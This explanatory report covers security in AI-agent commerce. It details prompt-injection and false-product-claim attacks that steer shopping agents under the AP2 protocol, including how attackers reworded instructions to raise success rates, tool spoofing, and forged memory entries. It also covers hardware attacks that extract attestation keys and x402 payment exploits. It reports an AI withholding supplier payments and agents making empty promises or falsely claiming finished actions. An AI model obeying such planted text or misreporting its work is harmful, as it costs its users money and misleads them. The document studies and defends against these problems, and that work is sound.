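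Honest agents can also lose out when others misread their programs. In Glass's game, a strategy that another player mistook for an exploiter lost about five times as much as it would have by sharing with an undeserving player. An agent that wants others to trust it should therefore publish a program that is easy to read, even if that makes the program less sophisticated.

An opponent can also exploit a program that it reads correctly. If the buyer's program accepts any price up to 149, the seller can run a private copy, find the limit and demand 149, which leaves the buyer a gain of 1. Sun and colleagues describe the same advantage on blockchains, where operators can simulate other people's transactions as often as they like before placing their own. In Glass's tournament, one successful strategy took everything from players whose text showed that they would share with anyone. The buyer can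 protect itself by publishing only its rule to pay on delivery and keeping its price limit secret, but it must then show that the secret part cannot override the public rule.

### What a hash or an outside test can show

The seller can publish a hash of its code, weights and instructions. Anyone who later receives the files can quickly check them against the hash. But the hash does not show that the seller's computer is running those files, and if the files stay secret, it does not reveal what they do.

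This gap matters most when an agent rents its model from another company. In *model substitution*, a provider advertises one model and answers with another, usually a cheaper one. According to *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), an audit should rarely accuse an honest provider or miss a dishonest one, even if the provider takes countermeasures. Users typically see only the text of the answers, and *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) warns that audits based on output alone often give little protection against realistic substitution.

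A provider can make detection harder by substituting another model for only some answers. *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for individual responses that remain unusual for the advertised model across temperature settings, which control how random a model's output is. Honest providers also use different settings and hidden instructions, which shift their responses. When earlier tests allowed for these differences, they had no power to detect a 10% substitution from 200 requests. *API-TAIL* drew on 143,955 responses, including some from 26 honest services. Tests of this kind can expose a provider that cheats regularly, but a seller that switches models only for the one answer that decides a deal leaves them almost nothing to detect.

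### Attestation by trusted hardware

Trusted hardware can be used to check that a running program matches the published one. The processor encrypts the program's memory, measures the software when it starts and signs the measurement. A chain of certificates links the signing key to the manufacturer. According to *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025), this lets one company run the chip while another secures it and the customer controls the data. The Airlock relies on the same kind of check.

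A valid attestation shows that a genuine chip started a particular program, provided the chip's key is still secret. The buyer still needs to know what that program does and which inputs it accepts. If the program fetches its instructions from the seller after starting, the attestation does not cover them.

Large language models can now run under hardware protection with little loss of speed. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, compared protected and unprotected runs on the same machine. Protection slowed the models by about 1–3% when the software was configured well, and by 30–40% in unsuitable configurations. Both work for the company Confidential.ai, and they measured only performance and assumed the hardware was secure.

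Trusted hardware also lets an agent commit to forgetting, which people cannot do. Schlegel and Sun analyse games in which a player can erase chosen observations and the other players can see that it has done so. One application is selling information, since a buyer wants to inspect a dataset before paying but no longer needs to pay once it has a copy.

Suppose datasets are offered at 100 each, and half are worthless while the rest are worth 150 to the buyer. A buyer who cannot inspect them expects to lose 25 per purchase and refuses. If the buyer's agent can inspect the data inside trusted hardware, it buys the good datasets and deletes the rest. The buyer then gains 25 on average per offer, and honest sellers get paid. This works only if the program cannot save a copy of the data and the buyer cannot read the memory while the agent works.

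### Physical attacks on trusted hardware

Since 2025, researchers have shown that someone with physical access to a server can read that memory cheaply. All three attacks below use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot.

| Attack | Device | Memory type | What the attacker gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Under 50 euros | DDR4 | Read and write access to memory protected by Intel's SGX; also breaks AMD's SEV-SNP |
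| WireTap | Under $1,000 | DDR4 | The SGX attestation key |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | DDR5, the newer type | Attestation keys for Intel's SGX and TDX; signing keys from programs protected by SEV-SNP |

In Battering RAM, the interposer behaves normally while the machine starts and passes its checks. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the attacker then flips a switch to make the device redirect protected addresses to locations the attacker controls. KU Leuven, whose researchers developed the attack with the University of Birmingham, says that it leaves no trace and that data-centre maintenance staff could carry it out.

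WireTap (SecurityWeek, *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*) and TEE.fail only observe the memory. Both work because these chips always encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) explains how this reveals a key. To produce a signature, the processor fills a table with values and then looks up entries chosen by the digits of a secret number. The attacker records the encrypted form of each entry as it enters the table, watches which ones the processor fetches, and works out the digits. A single signature is enough to reveal an Intel attestation key. The attackers also modified the operating system to control when the protected program ran, which a machine's operator can easily do.

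An attacker with such a key can sign a false attestation for any program without running anything in protected hardware. Chuang and colleagues extracted theirs from machines that Intel's system classed as fully trusted. They also presented an attestation from another computer's NVIDIA processor as their own, which let a language model service pass the check while running without any protection. They showed that an operator of a system that assembles Ethereum blocks could read users' transactions and front-run them without detection.

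The manufacturers consider such attacks outside the scope of their hardware's protections. Intel said it would not issue a formal vulnerability notice for WireTap or Battering RAM, although a memory mode on its newer processors adds protection against Battering RAM's address trick. Intel kept this position in a later announcement, *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD announced no plans for a fix in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Software updates cannot change how existing Intel chips encrypt memory. Sakurai (2026) concludes in *TEE Anchor* that waiting for robust new hardware is unrealistic for now.

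These replies are reasonable for a bank that rents machines in a guarded data centre, because the bank already relies on the data centre's staff. They leave a serious gap in agent commerce, where the other party often owns the machine. A seller that hosts its own agent can extract a key, use it to attest to the honest program, and run a dishonest one instead. A buyer that hosts the agent meant to inspect datasets and forget them can copy every dataset the agent rejects. If one unit of price is a dollar, a buyer who steals data worth 150 in each trade recovers the cost of a $1,000 device after seven trades.

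The buyer and seller can reduce this risk by using a machine that neither controls. Sakurai's system lets a data centre sign a certificate for the unique identifier of each of its processors. The verifier checks that the processor in the attestation is on the data centre's list, which adds about 5 milliseconds. A key stolen from another machine fails this check because the manufacturer's certificate ties the key to that machine's processor. The check doesn't protect against an attacker inside the data centre, so the buyer and seller have to trust its operator instead of each other.

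### Cryptographic proof of a model's output

A cryptographic proof can show which model produced an answer without requiring trust in the machine that ran it. In 2023, Sun and colleagues put the increase in running time at 10- to 20-fold for networks no larger than GPT-2, whose biggest version had 1.5 billion parameters. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, produced proofs for complete answers from models with about 32 billion parameters.

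Ordinary model calculations round numbers, so the result can depend on the order in which a processor adds them. A small difference can change one word of the output, which then alters everything after it. Solberg therefore converts the model into a version that uses only whole numbers and fixes every rounding step. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights, runs the model, and commits to the intermediate values. A proof then shows that all these values satisfy the model's equations. Random challenges reduce hundreds of billions of equations to a much smaller set of checks. Under the paper's cryptographic assumptions, a false answer would pass with a probability of about one in 10³¹.

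Generating a proof for 4,096 tokens (a token is a short piece of text) from Qwen2.5-32B took 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor and cost 6.4 cents. That is 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. The multiple is higher than the one from 2023, but the model is over twenty times larger and the baseline is fast graphics hardware instead of an ordinary processor. The proof is 135 megabytes and takes 19 seconds to check. An agent that processed a million tokens in requests of this size would need about $16 and more than six hours to generate its proofs. Proving one important decision is therefore affordable, but proving everything an agent does would be slow.

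The proof covers the whole-number version of the model, which picked the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions in one test. It also covers only open models, because about 20,000 proofs would reveal a secret model's weights.

Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights. According to Solberg, it has produced proofs of about 19 megabytes for outputs of Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters. By default, each proof checks a single token, and the system cannot detect that someone has cut an answer short. If an evaluator writes "The file is acceptable, except that half the rows are invented", a dishonest seller could present only the first four words with a valid proof. The contract should therefore require a fixed ending that the proof also covers. FlashProve also limits how many proofs one commitment to the weights can support. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) removes this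 limit, but needs about 32 bytes of storage per parameter, or roughly 13 terabytes for Llama 4 Maverick.

### Spot checks with penalties

A provider can avoid most of this work by committing to its calculation and proving only the parts that a checker later picks at random. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to every intermediate value and then reveals the values along one path through the network. For the model Llama-2-7B, committing took 5.8 milliseconds, whereas a full proof with the older system zkLLM took 388 seconds. The revealed data was larger, at 3.4 megabytes versus 183 kilobytes for the full proof. *TensorCommitments* (2026), another lightweight scheme, added about 1% to the running time of a model with 13 billion parameters.

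A spot check shows only that the selected parts are consistent, so a seller that cheats elsewhere may escape detection. The deposit must therefore be large enough to make cheating unprofitable. Suppose the seller promises to use a good model but can save 20 by using a cheaper one. If a check exposes this, the seller loses the price of 100 and its deposit of 30, so cheating is profitable unless the chance of detection exceeds 20/130, or about 15%. If the seller needs to falsify only one of a thousand calculations and the buyer checks 5% of them, the chance of detection is 5%, and the deposit would have to exceed 300.

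The checker must wait until the provider has committed before choosing which parts of the computation to check. Otherwise, the provider could compute only those parts correctly. The checks must also tolerate ordinary rounding differences, or the contract will penalise honest providers.

### A verified model can still break its promise

All these methods concern which program or model ran, and none shows that it will do what it promised. GPT-5.6 Sol withheld payment in the supply-contract experiment by Sajja and colleagues, and even perfect proof that it had written every message would not have got the suppliers paid. Proof that an agent runs a model with a better record gives the buyer some evidence of how it is likely to behave, but hidden instructions or an unusual offer can change its behaviour without changing the weights.

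The proof also covers only the model's output, so the software around the model can still ignore an instruction such as "pay the seller 100". The buyer and seller should give control of the money to a program much simpler than the model, such as an escrow that pays when the delivered file matches its published fingerprint. People can read such a program in full, and the model cannot override it. If payment depends on a judgement, such as whether the rows are accurate, a proof of the model's output can stop the seller from substituting its own evaluator, but the agreed evaluator may still be wrong.

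## Protecting an agent's decisions before it signs

An agent can run exactly the program it committed to and still sign a deal that its owner doesn't want. Suppose two sellers offer a dataset that is worth 150 to the buyer, one at 100 and the other at 140. The more expensive seller falsely states in its listing that the cheaper version is no longer available and that its own version replaces it. If the buyer's agent relies on this claim, it signs for 140, and the buyer gains 10 instead of 50. The signature is valid and the price matches the listing, so an escrow would enforce the deal even though the seller's false claim led the agent to sign.

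### How AP2 authorises a purchase

Google published the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 so that merchants and payment companies could check what a user had allowed an agent to buy. Version 0.2 followed in April 2026. That month the FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry group that develops login standards, announced that it would draw on AP2 for its own agent payment standards.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines five roles. The shopping agent finds products, fills the cart and carries out the purchase. The merchant supplies the goods, and the merchant's payment processor takes the money. The credential provider, typically a digital wallet, holds the user's payment details. The trusted surface is a screen on which the user reviews and approves the purchase, and it must run on ordinary code instead of a language model. If the user is present, a purchase goes as follows:

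1. The shopping agent assembles a cart with the merchant, which signs a checkout listing the items and the price.
2. The agent asks the credential provider for the user's payment methods and picks one.
3. The agent prepares a checkout mandate, which covers the goods, and a payment mandate, which covers the amount, the payee and the payment method. Both contain a hash of the merchant's signed checkout, so nobody can attach the payment to a different cart.
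4. The trusted surface shows the mandates to the user and signs them once the user approves.
5. The credential provider checks the payment mandate and issues a payment token for this purchase.
6. The merchant checks the checkout mandate against its own cart, and its processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout. Both return signed receipts.

If a user wants the agent to buy something later, the user instead signs "open" mandates, which set limits and name the agent's public key. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* lists the available limits, which include permitted merchants, acceptable items, a price range and a total budget. When the agent finds a suitable offer, it signs "closed" mandates for that purchase with its own key. The merchant and the credential provider check that the closed mandates stay within the limits, and either can ask the user to confirm.

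| Signature | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Merchant's, on the checkout | The merchant offers these items at this price | Whether the product description is true |
| User's, on closed mandates | The user approved this cart and payment | Whether the agent overlooked a better offer |
| User's, on open mandates | The user approved these limits for this agent | Whether the limits match the original request |
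| Agent's, on closed mandates | The holder of the agent's key chose this purchase | Why the agent chose it |

The company that provides the agent can also sign in place of the user if the merchant and the credential provider trust it, in which case they rely on its assurance that the user approved. According to Nishant Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, AP2 standardises how users give consent, while Mastercard's Verifiable Intent standardises the evidence of that consent. Such evidence helps settle disputes but does not improve the agent's decision.

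AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection and treats every AI agent as a potential attacker. It relies on the limits in the mandates to contain the damage. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) identifies two gaps in this approach. AP2's sample agent for purchases with the user present leaves the list of limits empty, and the accompanying software treats an empty list as imposing no limits. The request for payment methods also comes before any mandate exists, so no mandate can restrict it.

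### Product listings that steer the agent

In January 2026, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta published *Whispers of Wealth*, an early test of these weaknesses. They built a shopping system on the first version of AP2, with four agents all running on Gemini-2.5-Flash, and always asked it for outdoor basketball shoes. When a product description contained a hidden instruction to rank that product first, the system did so in all 10 trials, compared with none of the 10 trials without the instruction. In six trials, the ranking clearly contradicted the user's preferences. They also posed as a malicious user trying to obtain another customer's data, and succeeded in 2 out of 10 trials.

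With so few trials, the true rate could be as low as 72% for the ranking attack and anywhere from 6% to 51% for the data leak. The study used one model and one shopping request and tested no defences. A high ranking counted as a successful attack, although the user would still have seen the cart before paying.

In September 2026, Louck and colleagues reported a much larger test, using AP2's unmodified version 0.2 sample agents. A malicious merchant controlled only the text of its listings. The researchers called these attacks "whispers" and classified them by what the text tried to change.

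| Merchant's text | Model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Instructs the agent to look up another user's payment methods | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 90% of 50 scenarios |
| Instructs the agent to alter the cart, for example by adding an item or raising a price | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 56% of 50 scenarios |
| Falsely claims that a cheaper product is unavailable or out of date | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 73.3% of 90 scenarios |

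The researchers refined the wording of the instructions over three rounds without changing the model, and the attacks' success rate rose from 32% to 90% for the account lookups and from 14% to 56% for the altered carts. The figures therefore show what a persistent attacker can achieve, and a first attempt would probably succeed less often. The rows also cannot be used to rank the attacks, because the older model accepted the false product claims in only 23.3% of scenarios.

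A false claim about a product contains no instruction, so it isn't prompt injection in the strict sense, and training a model to ignore hidden instructions doesn't address it. Recent Claude Opus models followed an instruction to promote a product in only 3.3% to 4.4% of scenarios. When Louck and colleagues used a false claim instead of an instruction, 27 models from six companies acted on it in 71.8% of trials. The two tests used different scenarios, so the comparison is only approximate.

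Two models resisted almost all of the 32 false claims in that test. Claude Opus 5 accepted none, and Kimi K3 accepted 3.1%. In a related test, Claude Opus 5 checked availability with the merchant or suggested a third product. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted false claims in more than 60% of scenarios, well above the rate for the older Flash-Lite model. These results suggest that training can produce the right behaviour, but a buyer can't expect to get it by paying for a more capable model.

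The problem also occurs outside AP2. On two unrelated agent platforms, the false claim changed the agent's choice in 59 of 60 trials, compared with none of 60 without it. Google's consumer assistant rejected the claim all eight times when the researchers pasted it into the chat, but followed it all 12 times when it read the same sentence on a web page. These are small samples, but they suggest that the assistant's protection covered text the user entered but not the pages it fetched, which is where a merchant's text would appear.

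### Tool results and messages that widen an agent's authority

A merchant can also influence the limits that the agent asks its user to sign. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, August 2026) demonstrates this in an analysis of AP2 version 0.2. In its example, a user asks for one camera costing at most $50 and leaves the agent to buy it. The merchant writes in its catalogue that the purchase may need authorisation for up to $80. The merchant's quotation tool then returns a price range of $50 to $80 and names no payee. The agent's software copies the range into the open mandate and omits any restriction on who may receive the money.

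A second agent is supposed to compare mandates with the user's request, but a recent change to its instructions lets it accept deviations that the circumstances seem to justify, so it raises no objection. The trusted surface presents the $80 maximum as a way to allow for checkout costs, and the user approves it. The merchant then charges $80 for the same camera. The attack depends on an inattentive user, since the higher limit appears on the screen.

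Other demonstrated attacks targeted the connections between agents. On a platform where several companies' agents share a set of tools, a competitor registered a tool under almost the same name as the real quotation tool. The fake tool answered requests correctly while collecting transaction details, then used those details to call functions reserved for the credential provider. In another case, an attacker answered a discovery request with an address that differed from the real one by one character. The agent accepted it and fell back to AP2's first version, which has weaker protection against reuse of signed authorisations.

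A fraudster can also mislead the companies that check the payment. According to AP2's documentation, the trusted surface collects the risk information in a payment mandate. But Aviv and colleagues found that in the reference software, the shopping agent could fill in this field itself. A fraudster with a stolen card could therefore report a low risk and falsely record that the cardholder had passed an extra identity check.

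The analysis covers five ways of deploying AP2 and lists 48 threats, eight of which are rated high severity in at least one deployment. One researcher assigned the ratings. Eight outside experts then scored a sample of the threats and chose the same severity band in 111 of 120 cases. No complete public deployment of AP2 existed, so the team built its own test system. Its demonstrations show that the attacks are possible, but the paper gives no success rates.

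The team also built a scanner that looks for these weaknesses in an AP2 system before launch. It found all six planted weaknesses in the system with shared tools, but only three of five in a system with several agents on each side. The weaknesses it missed included manipulation of the agent's information before signing, so a clean scan is weak evidence that an agent will choose well.

### Comparing records instead of judging text

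Louck and colleagues propose a defence that compares records a merchant's wording can't change. It mostly avoids deciding whether the merchant's text is honest.

To protect payment details, the system does not let the agent name an account. The agent supplies only its login session identifier and receives a single-use token tied to that user, cart and merchant. Having the credential provider refuse any request for someone else's account would be simpler and would also have stopped the leak, but the token has the added benefit that no other merchant can use it.

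To protect the cart, the system records the identifier, price and currency of each product when the merchant displays it. It later rejects the cart if an item or price doesn't match the record, the quantity exceeds the request, the total is wrong, or the money would go to anyone other than the merchant that displayed the product. The table shows how this and the other defences performed.

| Defence | Result in the tests | Cost to honest users | How an attacker can adapt |
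|---|---|---|---|
| Tie account lookups to the login session | Blocked lookups of other users' accounts | No false alarms | Rewording has no effect |
| Compare the cart with the recorded listing | Blocked all seven types of altered cart | No false alarms | Steer the choice between genuine listings |
| Limit the payee and the price | Blocked all 634 redirected payments and all 534 inflated prices | Not measured | Overcharge within the limit |
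| Ask before buying anything above the cheapest match | Flagged all 68 carts that resulted from false product claims | A prompt for all 16 legitimate premium purchases without a budget | Promote a bad product at the lowest price |
| Scan listings for suspicious text | Caught some hidden instructions | 12% false alarms in a test with varied honest text | Rewording evaded it for 79% of cart attacks and 17% of account lookups |

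Both comparisons with records run on an ordinary laptop processor and need no extra call to an AI model. They should hold against an attacker who knows how they work, because they involve no judgement that better wording could influence. However, the cart check depends on an accurate record of what the merchant displayed. Louck and colleagues assume that an honest shopping agent makes this record, although AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker. Ordinary code outside the language model should therefore make this record instead.

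The cart check accepted all 68 carts that resulted from false product claims, because each contained a real product at its displayed price. In the dataset example, it would accept the purchase at 140. Comparing the cart with the meaning of the request doesn't solve this either. Louck and colleagues tried a language-based comparison, but it also rejected many legitimate carts, because a general request such as "running shoes" doesn't closely resemble any particular product.

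### Spending limits and human approval

A spending limit on each purchase caps the loss even when the agent believes everything it reads. If the buyer sets a limit of 110, a seller asking 140 can't make the sale. A seller who knows the limit can still ask 110, which costs the buyer 10 more than a competing offer of 100. Across a hundred purchases, that adds up to 1,000, so an agent that buys repeatedly also needs a limit on its total spending.

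AP2's price limit did not block any of the 597 carts in which the merchant had added an unrequested item without changing the total. Comparing the cart with the listing catches these carts. AP2's list of acceptable items should catch them too, because AP2's rules require the whole cart to match the list, but the tests did not include that restriction.

The limit must also come from the user. Aviv and colleagues recommend that the trusted surface refuse to sign a maximum above the user's stated limit, and that it show clearly when a mandate doesn't restrict the payee. This would stop the camera attack, however persuasive the merchant's text was, if the user entered the $50 directly. If the agent passes on the figure after reading the merchant's page, the trusted surface has no independent limit to check it against.

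Human approval can catch a bad choice within the limit, but attackers can evade a fixed approval threshold by staying just below it. If the buyer's agent needs approval only above 120, the seller can charge 119. To avoid this, Louck and colleagues propose requiring approval whenever the agent picks a product more expensive than the cheapest one that meets the request. The drawback is that the user must also approve every legitimate premium purchase, unless they have stated a budget.

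A budget protects only against attacks that exceed it, although Louck and colleagues conclude that it removes the unnecessary prompts without weakening the protection. As they describe the rule, a buyer with a budget of 149 would receive no prompt before paying 140, even if the same dataset was available for 100. A tight budget is therefore safer than a generous one, and an owner who can't estimate the price may do better to keep the prompts.

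The prompt also has to show the cheaper alternative, because a user who sees only "dataset, 140" has no reason to object. The system should take the alternative from the catalogue, because an agent that believes the cheaper version is unavailable may leave it out of its own summary. The protection still depends on the user reading the prompt, and none of these studies measured how often real users would approve without looking.

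### Separating instructions from untrusted data

Google describes telling a user's commands apart from untrusted content as a critical challenge for agents. Developers can mark outside text as data, train a model to ignore instructions within it, or divide the agent in two. In a divided agent, one model plans from the user's request and controls the tools, while an isolated model reads the outside text. According to Louck and colleagues, CaMeL, one such design, reduces an agent's performance on ordinary tasks by several percentage points. Another defence, MELON, runs the model again and compares the results, which adds seconds to each request.

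Louck and colleagues consider such costs too high for a payment company that handles large volumes, but they may be acceptable to an individual buyer. Task Shield, which uses another model to check whether each action serves the user's task, costs about a tenth of a cent per request, which is negligible for a 100-dollar purchase.

None of these methods can establish whether a product claim is true. A divided agent with a sound plan to buy the cheapest dataset still has to find out which datasets are available. It should ask a source that the seller making the claim doesn't control, such as the seller of a cheaper version.

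*After the Attacker Leaves* (2026) reports a shopping test in which a forged customer question on a product page told the agent to store a new payment address in its memory, which would have redirected later purchases too. GPT-5.4 compared this with the official payment instructions on another product's page, refused to store the address and placed the order correctly. This was a single case, and the model had a genuine page to compare with the forged text. If an attacker controlled every page the agent read, the agent would have no such evidence, so a payment address should come from a fixed list and never from the agent's memory.

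### Promises made in conversation

Agents also make promises that no mandate covers. A seller's agent may write "I'll send the corrected rows tomorrow", although it runs only when it receives a message. *Empty Commitments*, published in October 2026, defines an empty commitment as a promise to act later that the agent's tools and settings make impossible to keep. The agent may lack the necessary tool, may not be running at the promised time, or may promise something on behalf of a person it cannot contact.

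The study also counts two related failures. An agent may claim to have done something it hasn't, such as setting a reminder. It may also promise to act but not call a suitable tool that it has. All of these failures are detectable as soon as the agent replies. The researchers' checker extracts each promise, compares it with what the agent's settings allow, and looks for the tool call that would carry it out.

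One study tested four openly available models, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, on 293 requests such as reminders and callbacks. Without tools or any information about their own limits, the models failed in 45.9% of replies. They made an empty promise in 37.2% and claimed to have done something they had not in 8.7%. GPT-6.1 Sol had a lower failure rate of 4.4%, mostly because it said that it couldn't do what the user asked, though it also judged its own replies.

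The smaller models failed in 26.2% of replies to requests taken from real voice commands, but in 51.7% of replies to requests that the researchers wrote from templates. The checker sometimes mistook a careful answer for a promise. After a cautious correction for this, the overall failure rate would still be at least 31.5%.

The researchers tested three remedies. The table gives the change in failure rate, in percentage points, for the smaller models, which failed in 14.8% of replies when they had a scheduling tool.

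| Remedy | Failures without tools | Failures with a scheduler | Refusals of feasible requests, with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the model what it can and can't do after replying | −20.9 | No clear change | +1.9 |
| Also instruct it to call the right tool or decline | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check each reply and have the model rewrite bad ones | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

Checking and rewriting the reply works best, but it only removes the false promise and doesn't set a reminder if the user needed one.

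A dishonest counterparty could exploit this behaviour, although the study tested only requests from users, not dealings between agents. Suppose an escrow pays the seller 100 unless the buyer complains by a deadline. The seller delivers a worthless file and asks the buyer's agent to have its owner inspect it before the deadline. The agent promises to remind the owner, reports that everything is arranged, and never runs again. The deadline passes without a complaint, and the escrow pays the seller.

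With the usual deposit of 30, a seller earns more by delivering a faulty file than by delivering honestly if the chance that the buyer misses the complaint deadline exceeds 54%. To estimate that chance beforehand, the seller can ask for a harmless follow-up and see whether it arrives. The seller's agent can also falsely promise to fix the file tomorrow, which may lead the buyer to hold back a complaint until it is too late.

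The buyer can't run the study's checker on the seller's agent without knowing that agent's tools and settings, but it can ignore any promise not recorded in the system that enforces the deal. If the seller wants another day to correct the file, both sides should sign a later complaint deadline and register it with the escrow. Until they do, the buyer's agent should keep to the original deadline. To meet its own deadlines, the buyer should have ordinary software schedule the inspection when the file arrives, so that a complaint doesn't depend on a language model's memory of what it said.

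## Binding each payment to one promise

A deal can go wrong even after a buyer's agent chooses the right dataset and signs a payment that its owner wants. Someone may attach the signature to a different item or use it twice. The seller may also deliver the dataset because the signature is valid, then find that the payment fails.

Researchers have studied these failures most closely in x402, a protocol that lets agents pay per request for data, web pages and computing. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, released it in May 2025 and named it after the web's status code 402, "Payment Required". *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites more than 150 million payments worth over $40 million, an average of about 27 cents each.

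### How an x402 payment works

Suppose the dataset seller also sells single tables at a price of 1 each.

1. **Request.** The buyer's agent asks the seller's server for a table. The server replies with code 402, the price and a receiving address.
2. **Signature.** The agent signs an authorisation to transfer 1 to that address. It includes an expiry time and a nonce, a number that the payment contract accepts only once. The agent then repeats the request with the authorisation attached.
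3. **Verification.** The server sends the authorisation to a facilitator, a company that checks the signature and the buyer's balance.
4. **Settlement.** The facilitator submits the authorisation to the blockchain, which moves the money and marks the nonce as used.
5. **Delivery.** The server sends the table. Many servers do this straight after verification, because settlement takes time.

To verify a payment, an x402 facilitator only reads the buyer's balance. Unlike a card issuer, it doesn't put a hold on the money, so the buyer can spend it elsewhere a moment later. Settlement is also irreversible, so with neither a hold nor a refund, whichever side goes first bears the risk. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) points out that on the blockchain, an x402 payment looks like any other authorised transfer of the same currency. The blockchain record therefore can't resolve a later dispute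 about what the payment was for.

### Five conditions for a sound payment

*Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (Ling, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sets out five invariants, conditions that must hold in every transaction. In the table, r is the item, P(r) is its price, a is the authorisation, v is the amount paid and n is the nonce.

| Invariant | Meaning | Notation |
|---|---|---|
| Payment integrity | Every delivery has a confirmed payment from this buyer to this seller | delivered(r) ⇒ confirmed payment, buyer → seller |
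| Value consistency | The payment covers the price | v ≥ P(r) |
| Context binding | An authorisation buys only the item the buyer signed for | accepted(a, r) ⇒ item(a) = r |
| Single use | The seller honours an authorisation once, however many requests carry it | requests honoured with n ≤ 1 |
| Funds before work | Costly work starts only once the money is confirmed or locked | cost(r) > ε ⇒ payment confirmed or locked |

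The threshold ε is the amount of wasted work that the seller can tolerate. Ling and colleagues then looked for violations and traced each one to a flaw in the protocol, a library or a deployment. A protocol flaw affects everyone who follows the specification, a library flaw affects those who use that library, and a deployment flaw comes from the operator's own choices.

| Flaw | Invariants that fail | Where the fault lies |
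|---|---|---|
| Substituting one item for another | Context binding | Protocol |
| Using one authorisation several times | Single use | Software library |
| Overdrawing an allowance | Value consistency, funds before work | Protocol |
| Blocking settlement | Payment integrity, funds before work | Deployment |
| Inflating hidden computation | Value consistency, funds before work | Deployment |

### Paying for one table and taking another

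An x402 signature covers the receiving address, the amount, the nonce and the expiry time, but not the item. A buyer can therefore sign for one table and attach the authorisation to a request for another at the same price. This attack worked in all 100 of Ling and colleagues' trials. None of the four official software libraries they audited had a sound check against it. One library compared the request with an item name in an unsigned part of the message, where an attacker could edit it.

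The seller still receives 1, so the direct loss is small. But the buyer might pay for a public table and take a restricted one, or get around a limit on how often anyone may request a particular table. This opportunity is common, since 38% of the 868 hosts in a public directory offered several items at the same price.

The remedy is to include a hash of the whole request in the signed message, so that the signature fails for any other item. This requires a change to the protocol. Until then, a seller could use a different receiving address for each table, because the signature already covers the address.

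The checkout hash in AP2's payment mandates gives this protection only if the software compares it with the actual cart. Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* that a developer using AP2's library could leave out this comparison and still get a successful result. Another function identified merchants by name and website when the identifier was blank, so a different merchant with the same details could pass.

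Jiang and colleagues modelled x402, AP2 and two other protocols in Tamarin, a program that searches the possible sequences of messages for one that breaks a stated rule. They found 40 previously undocumented problems. For each, they repaired the model and proved that the violation disappeared while an honest purchase still worked. A flaw in a model does not necessarily affect every product. All 13 new x402 flaws could be exploited in Coinbase's implementation, but only five could be exploited in the two others tested.

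### Ten requests with one authorisation

Suppose a buyer sends ten simultaneous requests for a table, all carrying the same authorisation worth 1. If the server checks the authorisation in one step and spends it in another, all ten checks can finish before the first settlement. Each check passes because the nonce is unused and the balance is sufficient, so the server sends ten tables. The blockchain then accepts one settlement and rejects the other nine. The seller has delivered goods worth 10 and received 1, even though the payment contract worked correctly.

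An atomic reservation checks the nonce and changes its state in one operation that no other request can interrupt. If the nonce is free, the operation marks it as pending; otherwise it rejects the request. The first request gets the reservation, and the other nine fail before the server does any work. When the blockchain confirms the payment, the nonce changes from pending to used.

In *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol*, Li, Wang and Wang (2026) sent ten copies of one authorisation to a test server that kept no record of used payments, and the server made ten deliveries. Keeping a record eliminated the duplicates. In the worst round on a live test service, 1,000 simultaneous copies produced 248 deliveries and one settlement.

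Ling and colleagues saw a much weaker effect with Coinbase's own facilitator. They ran 50 rounds of 20 simultaneous requests each. Three rounds produced a second delivery and none produced a third, so an attacker would have received an average of 1.06 items for the price of one. The damage therefore depends heavily on how the server and facilitator handle the gap between verification and settlement.

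A reservation can also fail in several ways. If the seller runs two servers with separate records, the buyer can use the authorisation once on each, so all servers need to share one record. Li and colleagues recommend recording the payment together with the item, but this is safe only if the signature names the item. Otherwise, ten requests for different tables would each create a new record and succeed. The record must also outlast the period in which the server accepts the authorisation, or the buyer can wait for the record to expire and use the authorisation again.

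### Payments without a delivery

Accepting each payment authorisation only once can hurt an honest buyer whose connection fails after paying, because a second request with the same authorisation looks like an attack. Jiang and colleagues reproduced a related problem in the Machine Payments Protocol, developed by the payment companies Stripe and Tempo. The server accepted a payment but failed to deliver, and a simple retry started a new payment, so the buyer paid twice. Retrying with the original proof of payment avoided the second charge. The server should therefore record the buyer's right to the item as soon as it accepts the payment, and answer a repeated request with the same item.

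Someone else can also use up the authorisation, because x402's usual payment method lets anyone who sees it submit it to the blockchain. Li and colleagues copied an authorisation from a request and submitted it before the facilitator did. The money went to the seller, but the server found that the nonce was already used and refused to deliver. The researchers recommend naming the permitted facilitator in the signed message and having the contract reject submissions from anyone else. A seller could also check the blockchain for the payment before turning the buyer away.

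### Deliveries without a payment

A recent payment can disappear if the blockchain replaces its latest blocks. According to Jiang and colleagues, x402's rules for the Cardano blockchain let a server deliver while the payment is still waiting to enter a block, and recommend but don't require waiting for confirmation. In simulations by Li and colleagues, up to 5.18% of such early deliveries went unpaid. That figure largely reflects their assumption that 5% of recent payments would disappear, so it doesn't estimate how often this happens in practice.

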